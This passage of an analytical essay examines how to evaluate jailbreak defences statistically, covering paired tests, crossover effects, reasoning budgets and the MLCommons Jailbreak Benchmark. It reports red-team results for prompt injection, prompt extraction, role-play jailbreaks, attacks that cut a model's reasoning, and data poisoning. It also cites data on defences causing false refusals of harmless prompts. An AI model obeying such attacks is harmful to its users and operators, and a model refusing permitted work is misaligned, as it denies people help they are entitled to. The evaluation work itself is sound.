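The other ten regressions may still be real, because a high p-value from 100 prompts mostly reflects how few prompts there were. The thirteen cells that stayed at zero are also uncertain, since a model with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a long-run rate of up to 3.7% (Wilson interval, own calculation). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 138 prompts without a single harmful answer to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%.

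### DeepSeek under Erase-and-Check

The strength of the evidence for the rise from 0 to 11% depends on whether the 11% is a share of conversations or of records. The audit has 100 Erase-and-Check conversations per model but 300 records, because each conversation appears at three erasure depths. With 11 successes in 100 conversations, the p-value is 0.0007 and the interval for the rise is about 5 to 19 points. Counting 33 successes in 300 records would lower the p-value to about 0.00008 (own calculations).

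The identical rates at all three depths suggest that the three records share one answer, which would make the smaller figure wrong. The number of records counted as unsafe, 283, is not a multiple of three, so the filter's verdicts must have varied with depth, and the software probably reused only the answers. The cautious denominator is therefore 100, and the cell still passes with it.

The test shows that the two conditions differed by more than chance, but not that erasing text caused the difference. Erase-and-Check can only block, so it has no way to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Ordinary variation between runs is also a poor explanation for this cell, because DeepSeek produced only 6 successes in 500 records in the perplexity column. The likelier causes are a software fault or a difference in how the judge scored the two conditions (own inference). Although this is the best-supported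 regression in the audit, someone should inspect those eleven answers before citing it as a harm of Erase-and-Check.

### The perplexity column as a noise control

The direct way to measure noise is to run the same setup twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from one model with no true effect between them. The audit has no second undefended run, but its perplexity column comes closest to one because the perplexity test never flagged a prompt.

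Blocking by the filter's token-ratio rule could only lower the rate, so the column's two rises, 5 points on Gemma and 1.2 on DeepSeek, must come from noise or the implementation. Four of the nine regressions in the other columns are smaller than Gemma's 5 points, so there is little reason to attribute them to a defence.

The falls in attack success rate of 13 points on Phi-4 and 4 points on Granite are weaker evidence of noise, because the token-ratio rule filtered 27% of the records. If it had blocked 27% of the successful attacks on each model, the rate would have fallen to about 18% on Phi-4 and about 41% on Granite (own calculation). The actual rates were 11% and 52%. Blocking may explain part of the falls, but Pratap and colleagues don't report it by model, so the size of its effect is unknown.

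The p-value for Phi-4's fall also depends on the denominator. It is 0.016 if 11% means 11 of 100, and 0.0004 if it means 55 of 500, which would pass the Bonferroni threshold (own calculations). The audit describes the column as 100 conversations per model, scored offline at five thresholds, which supports a denominator of 100. But DeepSeek's 6 successes cannot come from five identical copies of one set of answers, because 6 is not a multiple of five, so at least some answers or labels changed between thresholds. Determining how many independent observations the column holds would require the individual records.

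### Counting flips instead of comparing rates

The tests so far treat the defended and undefended runs as if they used different prompts. In fact the same 100 prompts went through both, and a paired test can use that. For each prompt, the evaluator notes the outcome without the defence and with it. Let b be the number of flips from safe to harmful and c the number from harmful to safe. The change in the attack success rate is (b − c) / n, and McNemar's test uses

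χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test uses only prompts whose outcome differs between the two runs. If the defence has no effect, each of these outcomes is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so we test whether b and c differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

The chi-squared formula is unreliable when there are few flips. The appendix to *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to the binomial distribution below 20 flips and uses the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the variants in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found that the mid-p version does better than the traditional exact test, which is too cautious.

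Two invented defences show what the rates leave out. Each raises the attack success rate from 24 to 38 of 100 prompts.

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in both runs | 22 | 8 |
| Harmful → safe | 2 | 16 |
| Safe → harmful | 16 | 30 |
| Safe in both runs | 60 | 46 |
| Net change | +14 | +14 |
| McNemar p | 0.0007 | 0.04 |

Defences X and Y produce the same net rise, but only X's result passes the Bonferroni threshold. Almost all the changes X makes are for the worse, whereas Y changes the outcome of nearly half the prompts, some for the better and some for the worse. The developer of X should look for whatever breaks refusals on those 16 prompts, while the developer of Y should first check whether the defence does anything except reshuffle outcomes.

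Pratap and colleagues do not report flip counts, but their totals limit the possible values. For Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, b exceeds c by 14, and the total number of flips is between 14 and 62. The p-value could therefore range from below 0.001 to 0.08, and the cell would be significant after Bonferroni correction if there were fewer than about 20 flips (own calculations).

A rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) puts the true figure close to that line. Across many pairs of models on capability benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. With p at 24%, that implies about 20 flips (own calculation). The rule may not hold for jailbreaks or for a model compared with itself, but the audit's records are public, so anyone could count the actual flips.

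If a model's baseline is zero, the paired test can be run without records, because every success under the defence must be a flip from safe to harmful. DeepSeek under Erase-and-Check has b = 11 and c = 0, which gives a mid-p value of 0.0005 (own calculation) and confirms the unpaired result.

### Negative flips in other fields

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of updates to image classifiers, calls a harmful flip a "negative flip", meaning that the old model classified an image correctly and the new one did not. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy.

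Later papers found the same pattern in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips across several model updates and found more of them when the overall improvement was small. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses them in preference training. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea from accuracy to resistance against attacks. That case most closely matches a jailbreak defence that makes a model answer a prompt it used to refuse.

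Anyone who uses this measure should state its denominator. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all items, which gives 16% for defence X and 30% for defence Y. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the items the old model got right. With that denominator, the figures are 21% and 39%, because only 76 prompts were safe to begin with (own calculations).

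Yan and colleagues also divide the rate by the value expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. For both invented defences, that value is 76% × 38%, or about 29%. Defence Y's rate of 30% is close to what an evaluator would see if the defended and undefended outcomes were unrelated.

Some flips occur without any defence. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request with five random seeds. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, where the model samples freely, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests got more than one label across the five runs. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, 4.9% to 12.0% still did, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Labels would differ less often with only two runs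 and two possible labels.

Rerun flips should cancel out on average, but a single rerun can show a large net change. If 15 of 100 prompts flip at random, the rate will move by 7 points or more in about one rerun in eight (own calculation). Flips are also concentrated where regressions matter most, since Larsen found that within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable. A model such as Phi-4, which answers some attacks and refuses others, probably has many such prompts.

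### Does a defence help one model and hurt another?

Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, Granite's rate fell by 28 points, which is significant on its own, and Phi-4's rose by 12, which is not. This difference in significance does not show that the defence works on Granite and does nothing to Phi-4. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same inference in medicine, where researchers often see a significant effect in one group of patients but not another and assume that the treatment works only in the first.

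It is better to test the difference between the two effects. They differ by 40 points with a standard error of 9.3 (own calculation), so the defence almost certainly acts differently on the two models. This doesn't establish that it hurts one of them, because the effects would also differ if they were −28 on Granite and zero on Phi-4.

In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for the stronger claim. They distinguished treatments whose benefit varies in size from those that help some patients and harm others, and called the second case a crossover or qualitative interaction. For each model i, let D be the change in the attack success rate and SE its standard error. The test forms two sums:

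Q⁺ = Σ (D_i / SE_i)² over the models whose rate rose

Q⁻ = Σ (D_i / SE_i)² over the models whose rate fell

The test statistic Q is the smaller of the two. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) explains it as a distance: how far one would have to move the estimates, weighted by their precision, before no two effects had opposite signs. The cheapest way is to set all the effects on the weaker side to zero, and the cost of doing so is the smaller sum. With k groups, the p-value is

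p = Σ Binom(h; k − 1, ½) × P(χ²_h > Q), summed over h from 1 to k − 1

where Binom is the binomial probability of h successes in k − 1 coin tosses, and χ²_h is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. The sum grows with k because more groups give chance more opportunities to produce an effect in the wrong direction.

For Self-Denoised Smoothing, Phi-4 contributes (12 / 6.4)² ≈ 3.5 to Q⁺ and Granite contributes (28 / 6.7)² ≈ 17.5 to Q⁻, so Q is about 3.5. The other four models stayed at zero in both runs, so their change and standard error are both zero and the ratio is undefined. With such a group, Held's (2024) code in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* would give an undefined result, so the analyst has to decide whether these models count as groups.

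| Column | Q | Groups counted | p (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 3.5 | Phi-4 and Granite | 0.03 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 3.5 | All six models | 0.26 |
| Perplexity filter | 6.4 | The four models that changed | 0.03 |
| Perplexity filter | 6.4 | All six models | 0.08 |

A model that refuses everything in both runs could reasonably be left out, since it provides no information about the direction of the effect. There is also a case for counting it, because all six models were in the study and a model can rise from zero, as Gemma and DeepSeek do elsewhere in the table. An evaluator could avoid the dispute by deciding before the defended runs to count only models with a baseline above zero. Even then, testing all five defences would lower the threshold to 0.01, and 0.03 would not pass.

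The perplexity column is more worrying because, across all six models, it shows stronger evidence of a crossover than Self-Denoised Smoothing does, even though the perplexity filter's main test never fired. The token-ratio rule may explain the falls in that column, but not the rises. This test setup can therefore produce a crossover as large as the one seen under Self-Denoised Smoothing without a working defence (own inference).

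The test also assumes that the estimated effects follow a normal distribution with accurately known standard errors, and a rise from 0 to 5 successes hardly satisfies that. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) reviews earlier doubts about using the test in small samples and the common advice to keep the number of subgroups small. It also describes another test, based on the largest and smallest effects, that should do better when a treatment harms only a few groups. The two tests are equivalent when there are only two groups.

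Their example comes from a surgical trial in which cooling patients raised the share of good outcomes by 12 points among men and lowered it by 2 points among women. The difference between the sexes was significant at 0.03, but neither crossover test came close to significance. The choice of test can also determine whether a borderline result is significant. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalysed the data from the 1985 paper and obtained a p-value of 0.0403 with a newer test, compared with 0.0877 with the original.

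### Repeated answers, related prompts and missing runs

Generating several answers per prompt reduces the noise from random sampling. In the notation of Miller, ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between two conditions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of the answers to a single prompt. With K answers per prompt in each condition,

SE² = ( ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K ) / n

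The first term does not shrink with K, so repeating answers helps little once that term makes up most of the total. Wang found that sampling noise was typically the larger part in paired comparisons, which makes repetition worthwhile. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

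Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise unless the evaluator wants to know about the lower temperature, because the change alters the model's behaviour and can shift the average. An operator who runs a model at default settings needs results measured at those settings.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent observations. Semantic Smoothing has 200 conversations per model from a collection of 100 prompts, and if each prompt ran twice, the p-values for that column in the first table are too small. Different prompts can also be related. The audit's collection draws on a family of templates that circulates online, and if one version of a template jailbreaks a model, another version often will too.

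The remedy is to treat each family as a cluster. In Miller's checks on real benchmarks, clustered standard errors were up to three times as large as naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for clustering by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

Suppose the 100 jailbreaks formed 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. They would carry about as much information as 45 unrelated prompts, and the unpaired p-value for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM would rise from 0.03 to about 0.15 (own calculation). An evaluator can check for such families by labelling each prompt with its template before the test.

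Missing runs are a separate problem, because the prompts that crash the software may not be typical. Errors left 43 of the 600 Self-Denoised Smoothing runs without results. Pratap and colleagues report chi-squared values of 3.43 for Phi-4 and 16.09 for Granite, which can be reproduced only with 100 runs in every denominator (own calculation). So either all 43 errors occurred on the other four models, or the tests did not account for them.

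Possible missing runs would not undo Granite's gain, but they make Phi-4's already uncertain regression more uncertain. Granite's 28.0% could be 26 successes in 93 completed runs. Even if all seven missing runs counted as successes, its rate would rise only to 33%, and the fall from 56% would still pass the Bonferroni threshold. Phi-4's 36.0% could be 32 successes in 89 completed runs. Its rise would then be between 8 and 19 points, depending on how the 11 missing runs would have ended (own calculations).

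### How many prompts a 5-point regression needs

A 5-point rise means one more successful attack in every twenty attempts, which many operators would want to know about. With 100 prompts per condition and a baseline of 24%, an unpaired test would detect such a rise only about 12% of the time. The rise would have to be about 18 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, the usual standard (own calculations).

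Miller's formula gives the number of prompts required:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference for a single prompt. The z terms come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. In a paired test with one answer per prompt, V is the share of prompts that flip, minus δ². The table applies the formula to a rise from 24% to 29% (own calculations).

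| Design | Prompts for one planned test | Prompts with a correction for 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1,220 per condition | 2,470 per condition |
| Paired, 30% of prompts flip | 930 | 1,890 |
| Paired, 15% of prompts flip | 460 | 940 |

Pairing can cut the number of prompts needed by more than half, and it requires no extra runs if the evaluator keeps the outcome for each prompt. A defence that changes many outcomes needs more prompts to test than one that changes few. An evaluator who cannot run a thousand prompts for every cell can name two or three cells to test in advance, such as those for the models in actual use, and treat the rest of the table as exploratory.

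In a very small pilot, a change in the number of successful attacks may be chance. F41LUR3-F1R57, a group that publishes red-teaming reports, tested a structured safety prompt on three models with six attacks per condition. On GLM-5, successes rose from four to five, which the group reports as a rise of 17 percentage points. Two attacks that the model had refused succeeded with the defence on, so one attack that had succeeded must have failed. Two changes in one direction and one in the other are no evidence of whether the defence helps or hurts. The group notes that the result is not statistically significant, but it still labels the defence "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

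F41LUR3-F1R57 reports that, in a second pilot, the same kind of prompt raised the rate on one model from 20% to 30% and lowered it on another from 25% to 10%. A rate of 25% is impossible with the stated sample of ten attacks per condition.

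## Extra reasoning as a defence: attack types that move in opposite directions

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and operators can often choose how much reasoning a model writes. More reasoning usually improves results on ordinary tasks and needs no retraining or filter, so it would be a convenient defence. It is a transforming defence because the extra text becomes part of the context the model uses to write its answer.

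Researchers have tested extra reasoning mainly against three kinds of attack. Harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, ask for output the model should refuse. Prompt injection hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as a web page. Prompt extraction tries to make the model reveal confidential text from its system prompt. Papers report results for all three as "robustness", although injection and extraction are not strictly jailbreaks and extra reasoning affects them differently.

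### OpenAI's tests on o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They did not train the models against the attacks. They plot compute on a logarithmic scale and do not give its range in tokens in the text.

Many of the tests used maths problems. Each prompt contained a passage that the attacker controlled and the model was told to ignore. The attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. When the attacker filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, the attack success rate tended to zero as reasoning increased. It also fell to zero in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

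When the attacker's goal was an answer seven times the correct one, attack success rose with compute before it fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little compute cannot carry out the attacker's pattern. A study that compared only the two lowest compute settings would have reported a regression.

For harmful requests, the result depended on the attack. The team applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 requests and scored each request by the worst tenth of the responses. By that measure, robustness rose almost steadily with compute. But an automated attacker, a language model that learns from its failures and gets up to 25 attempts, succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.

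Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to the judge. The automated attacker usually starts by rewording the request to remove its harmful intent. The model then answers a question that OpenAI's policy may allow, but the judge compares the answer with the original request. If they are right, the flat line comes from a flaw in the measurement and doesn't show whether reasoning helps. Their explanation is based on reading samples, and a second judge that applied the actual policy would test it better.

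Tests with human attackers give some evidence that reasoning helps. Forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced, and expert judges assessed the results. Twenty working prompts were collected at each level, then tried at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
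| Success of prompts from other levels (n = 80) | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The bottom row probably overstates the benefit. All the prompts tried at level 1 had succeeded at a higher level, while all those tried at level 5 had succeeded only at a lower one. Part of the fall from 36% to 19% could therefore come from weaker prompts (own inference). Using the same prompts at all five levels would remove that problem.

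An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes the model think less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator could detect such an attack by looking for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, however, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. They suspect the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult prompts might cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

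### Open models with a fixed budget

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, their software cut off the reasoning and prompted the model for a final answer. If the model stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

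The table converts the approximate robustness rates they quote for individual models into attack success rates (own calculation).

| Attack type | Prompts | Model | ASR at 100 tokens | ASR at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 500 | QwQ-32B | 65% | 25% |
| Prompt extraction | 570 | QwQ-32B | 40% | 20% |
| Harmful requests | 450 | Qwen3-8B | 30% | 30% |

Across the 12 models, results for harmful requests changed only slightly with the reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are often ambiguous, so more reasoning doesn't settle whether to refuse. For injection and extraction, they had added an explicit rule to the prompt, such as not to follow any instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the model more chance to notice and apply that rule.

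The harmful requests came without any such rule, so the comparison changes both the attack type and the presence of a rule. Adding a written refusal policy to those prompts would show which of the two explains the flat result (own inference). The requests also had no jailbreak around them, so the result is weak evidence about role-play or other disguises.

### When the reasoning counts as output

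In the results so far, an attack counted as successful only if the final answer was bad. But many open-weight models and some commercial services also show the user the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead of the answer, extra reasoning made every attack type more successful. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness to extraction fell by roughly 60%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across models.

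Their explanation uses the formula for repeated tries, with each token of reasoning as one try. If every token has at least a 0.01% chance of revealing the secret or the harmful content, the chance of a leak is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 (own calculation). If a longer budget only extends the same text, any earlier leak remains, so this measure can only stay level or get worse, just as a baseline of zero allows change in only one direction.

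The harm also differs by attack type. A secret key or harmful instructions in visible reasoning are a real leak, even if the final answer is a refusal. An injected instruction that appears in the reasoning may do no damage if the model then ignores it. Wu and colleagues also make this distinction, which means the steepest fall they report, on injected instructions, may matter least.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove the problem if the model can call tools while it thinks. The team simulated this by telling models they could make such calls, then testing 750 injection prompts designed to trigger a call. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of them at 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% at 8,000. Extra reasoning improved the results for the final answer but worsened them for actions taken along the way, so injection needs at least two columns, one for each.

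### Thinking on and off in later models

Later work mostly compares two or three settings instead of tracing a curve. Wang and colleagues compared small open-weight models with and without thinking mode. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives results for plain harmful requests under standard and extended thinking. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) tested automatically generated jailbreaks against GPT-5 at several effort settings. VentureBeat and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary, report Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on models that operate a browser or computer.

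The table shows unsafe outcomes in per cent, converted from safety rates where necessary (own calculation).

| Model | Test | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Safety test | 24.4 | 48.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | Safety test | 0.2 | 25.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Plain harmful requests | 1.55 | 0.94 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5, minimal to low effort | Generated jailbreaks | 14 | 23 | *Jailbreak-Zero* |
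| GPT-5, low to medium effort | Generated jailbreaks | 23 | 0 | *Jailbreak-Zero* |
| Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Browser injection | 0 | 0.5 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer-use injection | 14.4 | 12.0 | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer-use injection | 0.39 | 0.43 | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |

Only the two small open-weight models and GPT-5 show large changes. The improvement on Opus 4.1 is 0.6 points, about the same as the combined margin of error for the two rates (own calculation from Anthropic's stated margins). On GPT-5, a small increase in reasoning effort made the attack more successful and a further increase stopped it entirely, so a paper that tested only two settings could have reported either a gain or a regression.

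Studies of Qwen3, a family of models whose thinking can be switched on or off, disagree about whether thinking makes the models safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), which used 2,000 harmful queries and Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, reports more harmful answers with thinking on at every size tested, with the widest gap in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that turning thinking on raises risk for the smallest and largest models but lowers it for the mid-sized ones. Its measures include how usable a harmful answer is, so the results for mid-sized models may differ because of the prompts, the measures or both.

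*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) shows that models with a reasoning switch still do some reasoning when it is off, so an on/off comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an adaptive mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model determines how long it reasons, and the operator's effort setting only influences that length. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of reasoning tokens used in each cell as well as the setting.

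One proposed explanation for the mixed results is how robust the model was to begin with. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra compute helps more when an attack resembles the training data, and finds larger benefits in models that were already robust. The Pangu result does not fit this explanation well, since that model was almost perfectly safe before thinking made it less so. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning lets a hostile prompt gradually change how the model frames the request, but they did not test this interpretation.

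When training data is poisoned, the effect of extra reasoning can depend on the attacker's goal, even with the same model and thinking budgets. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that made a model insert advertisements succeeded about 80% of the time at every budget. An attack that planted a false concept became 12% less successful between 512 and 2,048 tokens, then recovered at 4,096 and above.

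Reasoning inside a gate is a different case, because it can only change which prompts the gate blocks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared the F1 scores of attack detectors with and without thinking. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Thinking lowered F1 for every model tested, though only at low effort or with a budget of 1,024 tokens.

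### Seven defences on seven models

Results by attack type matter just as much for conventional defences, and a large study shows how easily they get lost. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences against six attacks on two Mistral models, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacks included role-play, a fake privileged mode and two methods that optimise the prompt automatically.

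They also measured false refusals on 500 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless or merely controversial. The table gives their average change in ASR and the average false refusal rate before and after the defence. The refusal averages are my own calculations.

| Defence | What it does | Models | Change in ASR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 7 | 0 | 15% → 15% |
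| SmoothLLM | Adds character noise | 7 | −13 | 15% → 24% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety reminder | 7 | −16 | 15% → 40% |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Adds an optimised suffix | 7 | −7 | 15% → 30% |
| In-Context Defense | Adds examples of refusals | 7 | −8 | 15% → 38% |
| SafeUnlearn | Removes harmful knowledge by fine-tuning | 2 | Not given separately | 9% → 41% |
| Configurable Safety Tuning | Fine-tunes on safety preferences | 1 | +1 | 19% → 95% |

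The last row shows the only regression named in the text. Llama 3 refused nearly all the harmless prompts after this fine-tuning, yet attacks succeeded slightly more often. Its undefended ASR was below 5%, so there was little room for improvement. A rise from 4% to 5% on 3,000 prompts would have a p-value of about 0.06 if the prompts were independent (own calculation). The prompts are not independent, because several attacks reuse the same five templates, so the rise could easily be chance.

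Mai and colleagues report an average fall of 27% for fine-tuning and 11% for the defences that modify prompts. These averages cover different models, because fine-tuned versions were available for only three of the seven. The two fine-tuning methods also performed very differently, and the comparison doesn't show how either would work on GPT-4 or Llama 2.

The same problem affects their overall score, which combines accuracy on ordinary questions, resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. Configurable Safety Tuning scores 0.31, compared with 0.63 for no defence. But the 0.63 is based on all seven models. Llama 3 alone would score about 0.80 without a defence (own calculation, assuming an ASR of 5%), so the loss is much larger than it appears in the published table.

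Seven models, six attacks and these defences give up to 228 defended cells (own calculation). The paper plots their ASRs but doesn't tabulate them. It says SmoothLLM's effect varied between models and attacks, but gives no numbers by attack. Readers therefore can't reliably count or test the regressions, and ASR could have risen in many cells even though it fell by 13 points on average.

### How the mix of prompts can reverse the total

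A pooled ASR weights each attack type by its share of the prompts. For two types A and B, where w is the share of type A, the pooled change is

Δ = w × Δ_A + (1 − w) × Δ_B

Suppose a defence lowers ASR from 40% to 20% for injection and raises it from 10% to 20% for role-play. One evaluator tests it on 80 injection and 20 role-play prompts, and another on 20 injection and 80 role-play prompts.

| Test set | Successes without defence | Successes with defence | Pooled change |
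|---|---|---|---|
| 80 injection, 20 role-play | 32 + 2 = 34 | 16 + 4 = 20 | −14 points |
| 20 injection, 80 role-play | 8 + 8 = 16 | 4 + 16 = 20 | +4 points |

For each attack type, both evaluators measured the same effect from the defence, but one would recommend it and the other would warn against it. The overall effect changes sign when injections make up a third of the test set, because a 20-point fall on that third cancels a 10-point rise on the other two thirds.

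The weight of each attack type in a pooled rate usually depends on how many prompts of that type the dataset contains. If a model had QwQ-32B's changes for injection and extraction and no change for harmful requests, the pooled rate across the three datasets of Wu and colleagues would fall by about 21 points (own calculation). An operator worried about harmful requests would see a large improvement even though the rate for those requests had not changed. In the test set of Mai and colleagues, four attacks that attach ready-made text to a request account for 2,080 of the 3,000 prompts, so a pooled rate mostly reflects those four attacks.

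A pooled success rate can change even when the rate for each attack type stays the same. Suppose injection succeeds 40% of the time and role-play 10%, with or without the defence. An equal mix of the two gives a pooled rate of 25%. If software errors remove some prompts from the defended run, leaving 20% injection and 80% role-play, the pooled rate drops to 16%, and the defence appears to have cut attack success by 9 points (own calculation). Comparing only prompts that finished in both runs prevents this.

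Each attack type therefore needs its own column showing the number of prompts, the baseline rate and the defended rate. The evaluator can also report a pooled figure if they state the mix of attack types. Expected traffic may justify a different mix, but an attacker who can choose the attack type will not keep to it.

Labels such as "prompt injection" can still be too broad. VentureBeat reports that injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. On a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. These figures do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the environment and the thinking mode both differ, but they show that a single column for injection could hide large differences.

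Dividing the results into more attack types leaves fewer prompts for each. If an evaluator splits 100 prompts evenly among five types, each type has 20, and a rate of 24% has a standard error of almost 10 points (own calculation). The evaluator should choose the types before running the test and collect enough prompts for each. Splitting the results afterwards until one type shows a regression would reintroduce the multiple-testing problem.

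## Paired baselines and judge error: the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

A model that gives a harmful answer to a jailbreak might have given the same answer to the plain request. ASR counts the answer as a successful attack either way, so it doesn't show how much the jailbreak added. To separate these cases, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, sends each harmful request both in plain wording and inside jailbreaks. Its benchmark compares models, not added defences, but the paired design is easy to extend to them.

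### The same requests, plain and attacked

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. The team used 264 harmful requests, called seeds, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They implemented twelve single-turn attacks but analysed only eleven, because of a limitation in the evaluator, a group of language models that judged the answers.

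The main metric is the Resilience Gap, which MLCommons introduced in version 0.5:

RG = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to attacked requests

A positive gap means the model was less safe under attack. Maple and colleagues call the plain condition the baseline, but in a defence evaluation the baseline is usually the attacked model without the defence.

Across all eight models, 11.08% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, a mean gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have a mean gap of about −0.5 points (own calculation), so the overall mean describes neither group. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

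Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size groups preliminary because they tested so few models. The difference also depends on how they divided the groups. They count Gemma 4 31B as large, although their stated limit for the smaller group is 31 billion parameters. Moving the model to the smaller group would lower that group's mean gap to about 16 points or less (own calculation). The choice of attacks may also have widened the difference, because the team picked the attack settings that worked best on three development models, two of them small. One of those, Qwen 2.5 7B, is also among the eight models in the benchmark, and the team acknowledges that this may have inflated its gap.

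The gap also varied by hazard. The table shows six of the eleven, with unsafe answers in per cent, rounded to one decimal place.

| Hazard | Plain | Attacked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6 | 16.7 | +15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7 | 17.9 | +14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2 | 14.8 | +9.6 |
| Hate | 17.7 | 21.8 | +4.1 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1 | 16.1 | +2.0 |
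| Sexual content | 20.3 | 17.7 | −2.6 |

Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards are within eight points of each other, so the gaps differ mainly because the plain rates do. Maple and colleagues explain that if models nearly always refuse a plain request, an attack has more refusals to overcome. A small gap can therefore mean that the models were already unsafe without the attack. The negative gap for sexual content is about five answers in 192 (own calculation).

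The rate of unsafe answers varied even more by attack type. It was 35.7% for role-play and templates and 32.8% for wrappers that ask for output in a fixed structure. For encoding tricks, direct override commands and two kinds of text perturbation, it was between 12.0% and 14.9%, only one to four percentage points above the plain rate.

The team does not publish each model's results by hazard or attack type, because it cannot yet give margins of error that include the evaluator's mistakes. Readers therefore know which three models have negative gaps but not which attacks or hazards caused those gaps.

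### Why a model can look safer under attack

Negative gaps are new to this benchmark. In version 0.5, MLCommons found that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. The two versions use different models, seeds, attacks and evaluators, so the change does not show that models have improved.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the negative and near-zero gaps, and their data can't distinguish between them:

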